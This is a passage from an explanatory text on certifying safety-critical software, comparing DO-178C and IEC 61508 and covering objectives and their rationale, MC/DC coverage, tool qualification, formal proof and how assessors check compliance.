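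The more detailed arguments often lack warrants. At level D, a developer shows that the high-level requirements reflect the system requirements by showing that they are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and trace back to them. Level C also requires them to be verifiable and follow written standards, and any algorithms to be accurate. Level B also requires them to suit the target computer. The standard doesn't explain why three properties are enough at level D but not at level C, so Holloway and Graydon could write only that showing the listed properties is sufficient.

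Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C does not define "accurate". The standard expects life cycle data to be complete, but they found no objective that directly requires developers to show that the software requirements are complete. They suggest that some assessors may insist on such a demonstration while others do not, which could explain why some applicants need much more effort than others to gain approval.

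The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale for it. Holloway and Graydon recount that the members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but agreed on few of the reasons, and that some of the disputes would have been intense. The members agreed even less about why an objective should apply at one level and not another.

People can support the same practice for different reasons. One engineer may want independent reviews because a fresh reader notices ambiguities, and another because authors take more care when they expect a reader. A regulator may want them because they leave a record. All three can vote for the objective, but to write a rationale, they would have to decide which reason justified it. They would have little evidence for that decision, because aviation's safety record reflects all the objectives together, along with the work of pilots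 and mechanics. The committee also had to keep DO-178C compatible with revision B, so it could retain most objectives without justifying them again.

The missing reasons do little harm while developers use familiar methods. An auditor can confirm that a review took place without knowing why the committee required it. The reasons matter more when a developer proposes a substitute, such as a mathematical proof instead of certain tests. The authority then needs to know what the tests were for to decide whether the proof achieves as much. Holloway and Graydon suspect that uncertainty about the purpose of objectives also contributes to the differences applicants notice between assessors.

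Rushby defends standards written by committee because the debate that produces a standard, and the skills that develop around it, may give stronger support than an argument one company makes for one product. He cites the independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, which found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, was worthless.

### Overarching properties

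The FAA has been exploring a way to approve products by argument. It began with a workshop in December 2015, according to Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. The aim was to find a small set of properties that would justify approving any product that had them, whatever methods its developers had used. An international working group, which drew on the reconstruction of DO-178C, settled on three:

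- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what its users, the regulations and the safety assessment require.
- Correctness: the product does what the description specifies under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

In the drone example, the requirements violated intent because they allowed the software to ignore a threat. A program that descended when the requirements specified a climb would violate correctness. A leftover test routine that could stop the engine in flight would violate innocuity.

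Intent explicitly includes completeness, which DO-178C does not directly require developers to show for software requirements. However, the properties do not cover how to carry out the safety assessment they require, and they depend on the people who commission the product knowing how to express what they need.

The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product had the properties. After European case studies revealed deficiencies in the criteria, the group turned to explicit arguments. Daw and Holloway call this a fundamental shift. Under DO-178C a developer negotiates only the activities, but under the new approach the developer would also have to propose and justify the objectives. In effect, each developer would supply the reasons that the DO-178C committee could not agree on. Assessors would have to judge the quality of an argument,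 which Holloway concedes takes training and experience and is not foolproof.

Holloway presents the properties as an option for developers in addition to DO-178C. A company could use DO-178C to show that a product has them. Nobody had proved that the three properties were sufficient, although since 2016 their supporters had challenged doubters to describe a product that had all three and still did not deserve approval. By 2019 nobody had done so. Holloway points out that nobody has proved DO-178C sufficient either. But airliners have flown for decades with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, which is better evidence than an unanswered challenge.

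Daw and Holloway list 14 case studies, including an autopilot, a geofencing system that keeps drones within set boundaries, and several tools that generate code. One examined a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The researchers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not be sure their data represented the conditions the battery would meet. An argument that exposes such a gap is useful, but it does not yet give the authority grounds for approval.

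The FAA had still not adopted the properties by mid-2026. That July, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the agency, that the FAA and NASA were considering them as the foundation for an alternative to existing standards. They concluded that the approach needed further work after trying it on a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. Developers can already propose alternatives to DO-178C, but in Europe, for example, they must show EASA that the alternative gives an equivalent level of safety and get approval for the particular product.

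The two authorities have also looked for a way to accept standards from other industries. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024) describes 20 criteria that a joint task force extracted from DO-178C, its counterpart for electronic hardware and related guidance. The task force planned to try the criteria on the car standard ISO 26262. It intended them for standards bodies and recognised working groups. It did not expect the authorities to use them when certifying individual products, because different assessors might reach different results.

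## Testing, code coverage and trust in tools

The software engineering code of ethics leaves engineers to judge which tests are appropriate, but DO-178C and IEC 61508 require them to write down the result they expect before they run a test. From level C up, DO-178C also requires them to measure how much of the program their tests have exercised.

CASS (2023), an association that publishes templates for assessors of IEC 61508, lists what a software validation plan must contain at every SIL. The plan must give the input signals with their order and values, the expected outputs, and any limits on timing or memory. It must also name who will do the work and include at least one test case for every software safety requirement. A plan that said only "check that the blade guard works" would fail. It would have to specify, for example, that when the cover rises past 5 millimetres at full blade speed,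 the power turns off, the brake turns on, and the blade stops within one second.

### Tests from requirements, then coverage

Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. Testers who work from the code tend to accept whatever it does as correct, and they cannot notice a requirement that the programmers never implemented. NASA (2001) gives these reasons in a tutorial on revision B, which introduced the coverage measures still in use.

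Good requirements-based tests also check the numbers in a requirement. Suppose a program must raise a flag when the altitude exceeds 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 would pass even if the programmer had typed 25,000 instead. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 would reveal the mistake.

Once the tests have covered the requirements, engineers measure structural coverage to find code that the tests missed. Much of this measurement concerns decisions, the true-or-false expressions in a program. A decision consists of one or more conditions, joined by operators such as "and" and "or".

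| Measure | What the tests must do | DO-178C requires it at | IEC 61508 recommends it at | IEC 61508 highly recommends it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Enter every routine | Levels A and B, as part of decision coverage | – | SIL 1 to 4 |
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | Levels A to C | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
| Decision (branch) coverage | Make every decision both true and false | Levels A and B | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
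| MC/DC | Show that each condition can by itself change the decision's outcome | Level A | SIL 1 to 3 | SIL 4 |

The recommendations for IEC 61508 come from Parasoft, which sells testing tools. Two other suppliers confirm that DO-178C kept the stricter requirements. Qt confirms this for decision coverage, which also needs independence at levels A and B, and Rapita Systems' *What is MC/DC?* confirms it for MC/DC at level A. Under DO-178C, a developer who has no acceptable explanation for incomplete coverage has missed an objective, whereas IEC 61508 lets developers justify using a different technique.

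### What a gap can mean

Engineers have to investigate a gap in coverage to find its cause. DO-178C lists four possible causes. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, found three of them when they tested the software that controls which way a small scientific satellite points.

- **A missing test.** Nobody had tested what happened if the satellite entered a certain mode with its solar paddles already open. The remedy is to write the test.
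- **A missing requirement.** The programmers had added a check that replaced implausible voltage readings with a standard value, but the specification did not mention it. Under DO-178C, the developers would have to write the requirement before testing it. If it was a derived requirement, they would also have to send it to the safety assessors.
- **Dead code.** The program contained a function for limiting the current-driven torque coils that no other part of the program called, because a different routine already did the job. Developers should remove such code.
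- **Deactivated code.** Developers sometimes leave code in a program on purpose for use in another configuration, such as support for a sensor that only some aircraft carry. They must show that it cannot run by accident.

A coverage gap can also help engineers find a coding mistake that all the tests have missed. In one of NASA's examples, the requirement is "A and (B exclusive-or C)", where "exclusive-or" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer types B instead of A. All four tests still pass, but they no longer achieve MC/DC, because the mistake has changed which conditions can affect the outcome. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the wrong letter.

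### MC/DC on one decision

Suppose the collision-avoidance drone must start a manoeuvre when it is airborne (A) and either its radar (B) or its transponder receiver (C) reports a threat. The decision is "A and (B or C)". The table shows the values of A, B and C in order for each test, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | Correct code: A and (B or C) | Mistake: A and B | Mistake: A and (B exclusive-or C) |
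|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | T | T | T |
| FTF | F | F | F |
| TFF | F | F | F |
| TFT | T | **F** | T |
| TTT (not needed for MC/DC) | T | T | **F** |

TTF starts the manoeuvre, so it alone runs every statement. Adding FTF also makes the decision false, which achieves decision coverage. Neither test has the transponder report a threat, so both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the transponder altogether.

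MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition, in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it:

- A: TTF and FTF
- B: TTF and TFF
- C: TFF and TFT

Four tests are therefore enough. TFT reveals the error if a programmer wrote "A and B", because the drone would then stay on course when only the transponder reports a threat.

All four tests would still pass if the programmer had mistakenly written "exclusive or" instead of "or". The drone would then respond to either sensor alone but do nothing when both detected the same aircraft. The four tests also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, so the coverage report would not reveal the mistake. Only TTT does. NASA notes that MC/DC does not require this test for an "exclusive or" and suggests that engineers consider requiring it. A tester working from the drone's requirements should still think of testing what happens when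 both sensors detect the same aircraft, since both are there to detect aircraft.

Engineers could avoid the problem by testing every combination, but a decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ of them. MC/DC usually needs only n + 1 tests. Some flight software from the 1990s had decisions with 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests a second, every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC would need 37 tests.

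### Whether MC/DC finds mistakes

Developers have long complained about the cost of MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents called MC/DC difficult and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Dupuy and Leveson noted that critics had published no data to support their complaints, because companies were unwilling to reveal details of their testing.

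Their own study used about 6,000 lines of satellite software written in C. They first tested it against its specification, then measured MC/DC with coverage tools and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. Most of the new tests found nothing wrong, but a few revealed important errors. When one test simulated a bad magnetometer reading, the program crashed in the code meant to handle it. The coverage work also showed that the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution after the solar paddles opened. Earlier tests had missed the error because it had so little effect on the simulated motion.

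The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that MC/DC was worthwhile and took little more effort than decision coverage. However, only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest the two measures are identical. They describe one problem that decision coverage could have missed, and it was harmless. Decision coverage could also have revealed the error with the paddles, though they attribute this to how the programmer happened to write the decision. The study is therefore better evidence for measuring coverage at all than for choosing MC/DC over decision coverage. It also covers only one program, as they acknowledge, and does not show what the same time spent on more requirements-based tests would have found.

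A Boeing engineer compared the measures mathematically for the FAA. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, asked how many wrong versions of a decision would pass a given number of tests. Three conditions have eight combinations, and the outcome for each can be true or false, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible versions. Each new test rules out half of those that remain:

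- Statement coverage needs at least one test, which leaves 127 wrong versions.
- Decision coverage needs at least two, which leave 63.
- MC/DC needs four, which leave 15, including the drone's "exclusive or".

The tests therefore detect about 50% of the wrong versions with statement coverage, 75% with decision coverage and 94% with MC/DC. For larger decisions, the minimum figures for statement and decision coverage stay close to these values, while the figure for MC/DC approaches 100%.

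Only the number of tests matters in this model, so any four different tests would score as well as the four chosen for MC/DC. The model also treats all wrong versions as equally likely, although programmers are more likely to confuse "and" with "or" than to write something unrelated. Chilenski therefore also planted small mistakes in decisions. Test sets that achieved MC/DC caught between 91% and 95% of them in decisions with two to five conditions. He did not compare these sets with random tests of the same size, and had no data on mistakes from real projects.

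Chilenski thought coverage was mainly valuable as a check on the development process. In his experience, coverage gaps most often came from undocumented design decisions. Most of these decisions should have become derived requirements with their own tests.

Developers can also make MC/DC easier to achieve by rewriting the code. A programmer could split the drone's decision into two statements:

threat = B or C

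manoeuvre = A and threat

Tests TTF, FFT and TFF now achieve MC/DC on each statement, as in a similar example from NASA. But they check the transponder only while the drone is on the ground. A program that ignored the transponder would pass all three unless the testers also inspected the value of "threat". In later experiments, tests that achieved MC/DC on code split up in this way found fewer faults than tests that achieved it on the more complex form. A coverage figure is thus a poor guide to how many faults the tests will find unless one also knows how the code is structured. Dupuy and Leveson found another drawback of simpler decisions, which led to nested "if" statements that were harder to read and more prone to error.

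The definition of MC/DC has also caused difficulties. The drone's decision could also be written as "(A and B) or (A and C)", but DO-178 then counts the two As as separate conditions, and no test can change one without changing the other. Chilenski recommended masking MC/DC, a version that allows other conditions to change as long as they cannot affect the outcome. It detected planted mistakes almost as well as the strict version and gave testers more ways to satisfy the measure.

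### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers usually measure coverage with a tool, and the tool can be wrong. NASA warns that some tools ignore part or all of a decision with too many conditions, so a report of full coverage could omit the program's most complicated logic. Many tools also add code to the program to record which parts run. Engineers then have to show that the added code has not hidden or caused an error, for instance by running the same tests with and without it.

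DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step in the standard and nobody checks its output. A coverage tool therefore needs qualification if nobody repeats its analysis by hand. A compiler usually doesn't need to be qualified because the tests exercise the program it produces. Any other tool that writes code, including an AI coding assistant, likewise needs qualification if its output goes unchecked.

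The companion document DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, with its own objectives, activities and records. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. EASA gives the level for each combination of tool and software.

| What a fault in the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software, as a code generator could | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
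| Miss an error, where the developer also relies on the tool to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An analysis tool that searches for possible divisions by zero would normally need TQL-5. If the developer of level A software also used its results to justify omitting certain tests, the tool would need TQL-4. Qualification applies to a particular use of the tool, so developers must assess the effects of any change to the tool or the environment it runs in.

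IEC 61508 has three classes of tool. El-Sayed (2024), in *Why Tool Qualification*, a talk for the testing company UL Solutions, describes them:

- T1 tools produce nothing that contributes to the running program. Examples are text editors and tools for managing requirements.
- T2 tools help with testing or checking. They can miss a defect but cannot create one in the program. Examples are coverage tools and tools that analyse code without running it.
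- T3 tools produce output that contributes to the program. An example is an optimising compiler.

For T3 tools, developers need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. El-Sayed criticises the second edition of the standard because its requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the SIL, and because it requires no analysis of the risks from tool errors. T1 tools need no qualification, though a requirements tool that lost a safety requirement could do serious harm. In El-Sayed's example of a SIL 2 product, the developers justify their choice of compiler by its good reputation and their own success with it on earlier projects. An auditor can confirm that they recorded this reason, but it is weak evidence that this version of the compiler translates this program correctly.

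Under the plans for the third edition of IEC 61508, the requirements for tools would depend on the SIL and on the chance of catching a tool's errors. A code generator for a SIL 4 function would need the highest of four grades of confidence if nobody checked for its errors, but only the lowest if the user could detect them directly in its output. This would bring the standard closer to DO-178C, where checking the output can remove the need for qualification.

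### When proof can replace tests

A mathematical proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, including those that tests miss. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets developers use proof instead of some reviews and tests. They must express the requirements and the program in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when it might not.

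Developers can use such a proof in place of tests that check small units of code against their low-level requirements. If the proof is about the source code, they must also show that it holds for the compiled program. Structural coverage is meaningless without tests, so DO-333 replaces it with other checks. Developers must show that the proof covers each requirement completely and that the set of requirements is complete. They must also look for unintended data flows and for code that no requirement calls for.

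*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of a tool that Cordeiro leads, describes bounded model checking, a way to analyse a program by following it for up to k steps and searching for inputs that would break a stated rule. The drone's decision has no loops, so the tool could check all eight combinations at once. It would find that the "exclusive or" version fails for TTT, a failure that the four MC/DC tests missed.

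If a program runs indefinitely, finding no failure in the first k steps does not rule out one at step k + 1. A method called k-induction can prove that the rule always holds by showing that it holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it must hold for the next one. Without such an argument, the search may still be useful for catching mistakes, but finding none does not justify leaving out tests of longer runs.

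A proof, like a test, cannot make up for a wrong or missing requirement. A proof about the code also cannot show that the real processor, sensors and wiring behave as the developers assumed, so DO-333 still requires tests on the target computer. EASA says formal methods may improve the detection of errors such as arithmetic overflow. For levels A and B, it also recommends considering run-time protection, because analysis of the code alone may not be enough.

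## IEC 61508: graded techniques and reasons for departing from them

DO-178C specifies the results developers must achieve and leaves most of the methods to them. Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, also requires certain results, but it adds tables that grade methods by safety integrity level (SIL). Developers can depart from the tables if the assessor accepts their reason.

### The software safety life cycle

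IEC requires developers to divide the work into phases and to specify the scope, inputs and outputs of each. Take the earlier example of a SIL 3 function that closes a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes its limit. The work on its software would go roughly like this:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the software's safety requirements from those of the whole shutdown system, such as how quickly it must close the valve and what it must do if the pressure sensor fails.
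2. **Validation planning.** They decide how to show that the finished software meets those requirements.
3. **Design and development.** They choose an architecture, tools and a programming language, write the modules, and test them first alone and then together.
4. **Integration.** They test the software on the controller that will run it.
5. **Validation.** They carry out the plan from step 2.

Engineers also verify the output of each phase and write procedures for operating and changing the software later. If a change affects an earlier phase, they must identify the affected modules and the activities to repeat. For example, a slower pressure sensor would leave the software less time to close the valve, so the engineers would have to revisit the timing requirement and its tests.

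IEC 61508 shows the software development phases as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side to the code, and the tests run up the right side, each opposite the stage it checks. Developers may use any other life cycle that meets the same objectives, and a small project can merge some phases. They must justify such changes on grounds of functional safety.

In *Using a Goal-Based Approach to Improve the IEC 61508-3 Software Safety Standard*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues (2015) complain that Part 3 still presents its requirements as if the V-model were the only choice. They adapted Scrum to the standard by keeping two linked lists of work. One holds the safety requirements, which they expect to stay fairly stable, and the other holds the remaining functions, which may change every few weeks. Developers record which functions affect which safety requirements, so that they notice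 when a change to an ordinary function could weaken a safety function.

### One technique table at four SILs

Part 3 has ten main technique tables in Annex A and nine more detailed ones in Annex B. The following table shows what the 1998 edition recommended for verifying software.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
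| Probabilistic testing | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis (examining the program without running it) | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing (running the program) | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Measures of the program's complexity | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

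The grades have these meanings:

- **Highly recommended:** developers should use the technique at this SIL or explain why they have not.
- **Recommended:** this is weaker advice, and developers need not explain each omission.
- **No recommendation:** the standard is neither for nor against the technique.
- **Not recommended:** the standard advises against the technique, and developers who use it anyway should explain why.

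No technique in the verification table has the fourth grade, "not recommended", but IEC 61508 also grades the choice of assessor. At SIL 4, for instance, it does not recommend relying on an independent person from the developers' own department.

The 2010 edition removed probabilistic testing and complexity measures from this table. It added traceability and offline numerical analysis, which checks the accuracy of a program's calculations, and highly recommends both at SIL 3. It still does not highly recommend formal proof at that level.

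Developers are expected to give reasons only when they go against the two strongest grades. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended...*, a help page from a maker of automation equipment, explains that developers "shall" give their reasons for some hardware techniques, which makes it a requirement. For software, they "should" give their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The weaker word matters less because Part 3 requires developers to use appropriate techniques in every phase and to document their choice. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique and can't say why has little evidence that the remaining ones are appropriate.

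Suppose the developers of the shutdown software want to omit offline numerical analysis. They could write in the safety plan that the software only compares two whole numbers, the sensor reading and the limit, so it has no rounding errors to analyse. An assessor could check this against the design and would probably accept it. The assessor could refuse if the software also averaged several readings and converted the result to another unit. A late project would not be a safety reason for omitting the analysis.

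### Three levels of rigour

The tables recommend techniques but do not specify how thoroughly to apply them. Myklebust and colleagues give the example of boundary value analysis, which tests a program at the edges of its permitted inputs. The recommendation does not state how many boundaries to test or how much testing is enough.

Annex C offers some guidance by defining three levels of rigour. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for developers and assessors, reproduces these definitions and the lowest level that Annex C suggests for each SIL.

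| Level | Grounds for confidence | Examples | Suggested minimum for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No objective criteria for acceptance, or only limited ones | Tests chosen by judgement; field trials | SIL 1 and 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give a high level of confidence | Tests with a coverage measure; a checklist with a record of which points the work covers | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Objective, systematic reasoning that the software has the required property | Formal proof | SIL 4, where available; otherwise the highest level there is |

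The levels apply to particular properties of the work, such as whether a set of requirements is complete. For the shutdown software, an experienced engineer might read the requirements and judge that nothing is missing, which is R1. For R2, the engineers could list every state of the system and check that a requirement covers each one. If the pressure can be normal, too high or unknown and the valve can be open or closed, there are six states. The check might show that nobody had specified what to do when the sensor fails while the valve is open. An assessor can repeat this check, but for R1 can only ask the engineer to explain the judgement.

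IEC's blade guard is a SIL 2 function, so R1 is enough for its software under this scheme, even though an operator could lose a hand if it failed. At the lower SILs, the standard therefore leaves much to professional judgement, as the codes of ethics do.

Annex C is guidance, and IEC warns against applying it mechanically because the properties can conflict. For instance, extra checks for bad data may protect a program against errors but make it more complicated and harder to understand.

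### Systematic capability and existing software

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, whereas systematic capability (SC) applies to an element that helps carry it out, such as an operating system. An SC 2 operating system is not sufficient by itself for a SIL 3 function. The developers would have to combine it with other elements to reach SC 3.

When programs share a device, developers must treat all the software as belonging to the highest SIL present unless they can show that the less critical parts cannot interfere with the more critical ones. The 61508 Association expects evidence that safety functions never compete with other functions for memory or processor time.

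Few developers write every part of a product themselves. For existing software, the standard has three routes to showing that it is good enough:

- **Compliant development:** the original developers followed IEC 61508 at the appropriate SIL.
- **Proven in use:** records of past operation support the claim.
- **Assessment of existing software:** engineers examine software whose developers did not follow the standard, and supply the missing evidence.

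A certificate for compliant development covers a particular version of a software element in a particular setting. Under the 61508 Association's guide, an assessor must check that the certificate matches the version, hardware and development tools in the new product. The certificate may leave out some of the software, such as the part that handles network messages. The element also needs a safety manual that lists its known faults, any unimplemented requirements, and the conditions for using it safely. Developers cannot use the element in a safety system without evidence to support the assessment.

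For a proven-in-use claim, the 61508 Association asks for auditable records of how many copies are running. Licences sold in untraceable blocks do not count, because nobody knows whether the buyers used them. The supplier must also estimate how many faults users failed to report, show that fault density is falling, and justify treating different versions as one. The claimed hours must support the failure rate for the SIL at a stated confidence level. Ladkin gives a figure of 46 million hours for a continuous SIL 3 function, which would take about 5,250 copies running nonstop for a year.

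The University of Edinburgh lecture *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) calls reuse on proven-in-use grounds "not generally acceptable" because a new setting may reveal new faults, as in Ladkin's maintenance-mode example. The standard does allow such reuse, and under the 61508 Association's guide, the assessor checks that the new use resembles the old one.

Engineers who assess existing software instead have to produce much of the documentation and evidence that its developers did not. They need a specification of what the software must do in its new setting, as precise as that for any other element with the same systematic capability. They also need a design description, reviews and tests of all parts of the code, and evidence that unwanted functions cannot interfere. This work is hard without the source code, so it may be impractical for a component whose supplier keeps its code secret.

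Developers can also combine the routes. An old release with a long record might qualify as proven in use. Engineers could then assess the changes made since that release and follow IEC 61508 for all later changes.

### How an assessor turns a clause into a check

CASS (Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems) divides Part 3 into numbered "targets of evaluation", each covering one or more clauses of the standard. The 61508 Association's guide expands the sixth target, on traceability, as follows.

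| Part of the target | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Clause | 7.2.2.2 of Part 3 |
| Objective | The software safety requirements trace to the safety requirements of the whole system |
| Guidance | Give each requirement a unique number; mark the safety requirements if the document also contains others; make it possible to trace any piece of code, design or test back to a safety requirement |
| Evidence to inspect | Each software safety requirement has its own identifier and a link to the relevant system requirements; anything changed or added after the agreed version has a link to a change request |

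Developers must meet the objective, but instead of following the guidance they may use other methods that meet the spirit of the standard. The assessor must then decide whether those methods are suitable. The assessor records the outcome on a form, the CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), which has columns for the target, the clauses, the supporting documents and the assessor's comments.

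For the blade guard, the assessor would look for the requirement to cut the power at 5 millimetres of lift and follow its link to the hazard analysis. If an earlier agreed version had specified 8 millimetres, the assessor would also look for the change request. If the request were missing, the target would clearly not be met.

Assessors must also look for signs of trouble that a check for missing links would not reveal. For example, if the 5-millimetre requirement had gone through six versions while the others had one or two, the engineers might not have agreed on how the guard should work. The 61508 Association requires the assessor to investigate such difficulties further.

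For the fourth target, the quality of the requirements, the assessor checks a sample of them. The sample should concentrate on requirements that often cause problems, such as those for timing, interfaces and complicated logic, and the assessor should enlarge it if they find difficulties. Two assessors using the same form could therefore examine different requirements and reach different conclusions.

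The guide is meant to reduce such differences by giving assessors a shared interpretation of the standard, but it has inconsistencies too. At SIL 3, the objectives of the fourth target list specification tools as highly recommended, while a note under the evidence describes them as only recommended. So whether a developer must give the assessor a reason for omitting such a tool depends on which line the assessor follows.

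### Results in one standard, methods in the other

Higher software levels under DO-178C add objectives and require more independent checks, while higher SILs under IEC 61508 mainly strengthen the recommendations for particular techniques and require a more independent assessor.

The difference is clearest when a developer wants to use a new method. Under DO-178C, the developer has to show that the new method achieves the objective, while under IEC 61508 the developer has to explain why they left out the old method, whose purpose the table does not give. Annex C helps, because the developer and the assessor can use its properties to compare the two methods. For example, if the old technique was there to show that the requirements are complete, the substitute should show that too.

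Neither standard keeps strictly to its own approach. DO-178C in effect prescribes a method when it requires MC/DC at level A, and IEC 61508 has many requirements about results. One of these is a complete specification of the software requirements, which the 61508 Association lists among the objectives at every SIL. It fills the gap that Holloway and Graydon found in DO-178C's treatment of completeness.

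Graded methods are probably the easier starting point for an inexperienced team, since the tables at least give it something to do, but they can obstruct a team that has a better method. Myklebust and colleagues argue that IEC 61508 is prescriptive in practice because developers need the assessor's agreement to depart from the tables, and whether they get it depends heavily on that assessor's opinion.

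### Whether the tables are well founded

Ladkin (2010) objects in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* that the tables mix very broad labels with very narrow ones. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, from writing specifications to checking machine code. "Reliability block diagrams" is one way to calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts.

A broad label such as "formal methods" also makes an audit harder. Suppose engineers design a program in UML, a widely used set of diagrams for describing software. Many specialists would not call this a formal method, because two engineers can read the same diagram differently. But if a tool translates the diagrams directly into code, the translation gives them an exact meaning, and the developers might reasonably claim to have used a formal method. An assessor who saw only the label in the plan could not tell what the developers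 had established about the program.

Ladkin's more serious objection is that nobody has shown a connection between following the tables and the quality of the software. Some companies have kept records of their results for decades, but those results reflect the companies' culture and long-serving staff as well as their methods. He knew of no reliable measurements at SIL 1 or above that depended on methods alone. He concludes that Part 3 does not require developers to demonstrate any property of the finished software, and calls the situation "disastrous".

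This conclusion goes too far, because developers must validate the software against its safety requirements, using pass/fail criteria. But validation tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, and Ladkin wanted developers to establish properties that hold for all inputs. He proposed that they write the requirements in a rigorous form, check them for consistency and completeness, and demonstrate that each later stage is faithful to the one before, down to the machine code. They would also have to name each technique and tool they used and state which property of the software it established.

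Ladkin also proposed new software SILs that tests could confirm, with failure rates of about 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per hour. Confirming these rates at 99% confidence would take 4,600, 46,000 and 460,000 hours of operation without failure. With 53 units running at the same time, the last would take about a year. Even the strictest of these new levels has about the highest failure rate that the present SIL 1 allows. Developers who needed a lower rate would have to add evidence from their proofs and other checks, and Ladkin had not worked out what evidence would be enough.

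Ladkin supports his approach by citing the British company Praxis. He gives one to three errors per 1,000 lines as typical of safety-critical code, and Praxis achieved up to 100 times fewer. By his own argument, the company's culture may account for some of this difference, so the example does not show how much another company would gain from the same methods.

Myklebust and colleagues attribute the weakness to how the committees worked. They say the members wrote down the practices they considered important without relying much on research into each one. The four researchers listed the techniques that Part 3 highly recommends at SIL 3, set aside those specific to safety-critical software, and interpreted the intent of the rest. They found that the rest were all ordinary good practice, such as coding standards, design reviews and testing.

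That finding is less striking than it sounds, because they had already removed techniques such as traceability and offline numerical analysis. They also relied on their own judgement of what is ordinary. They suspected that strict adherence to the standard might keep developers from choosing the best methods. They proposed to look for evidence of this in failed projects but reported no results.

Another complaint is the age of the techniques. According to the Edinburgh lecture, most of the design techniques described in Part 7 date from the twentieth century, and newer versions or other methods have overtaken all the listed formal methods. The lecture wrongly dates the last revision to 2002. It describes the material on coding, reuse, architecture and testing as still quite relevant.

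Defenders reply that the tables are starting points for discussion. Omron points out that they are "not checklists" that can guarantee safe software. Developers should consider their experience, the size of the program and the practice of their industry, and may choose techniques that the standard does not list. Part 3 of the standard also warns that selecting recommended techniques does not guarantee the required safety integrity.

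A default has some value even without strong evidence behind it, because a team that skips static analysis out of ignorance or haste has to notice the omission and explain it to someone else. The defence fits less well with the convention that developers who meet all the requirements may claim the target failure rate, since techniques that guarantee nothing can hardly justify a specific rate.

Myklebust and colleagues would prefer a goal-based standard, but they admit that this creates a new problem. If the standard required only that testing be "sufficient" for the SIL, someone would have to decide what is sufficient, which could be the regulator, the developer, the customer or the assessor. The tables leave room for the same dispute, but they give the parties a list of graded techniques to start from.

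### Exact properties and the third edition

IEC has since taken up much of Ladkin's case for mathematical methods. In August 2024 it published IEC TS 61508-3-2, a technical specification whose main chapters follow the order of his proposals, from formal safety requirements through design and source code to compilation and run-time errors. In the introduction, IEC concedes that software developed with the methods recommended in Part 3 can still fail while running.

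Suppose the shutdown software averages the readings from the working sensors by dividing their sum by the number of those sensors. If every sensor fails, it divides by zero and may stop. Engineers could use every highly recommended technique and still miss this mistake if no reviewer noticed it and no test included the failure of all the sensors. An attempt to prove that the program never divides by zero would fail and reveal the mistake.

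The specification replaces the vague term "formal methods" with "mathematical and logical techniques" and links particular techniques to the properties they can assure. A developer can then claim, for example, that a named analysis has ruled out division by zero, and an assessor can check that claim. According to IEC, successful use of the techniques increases the software's systematic capability.

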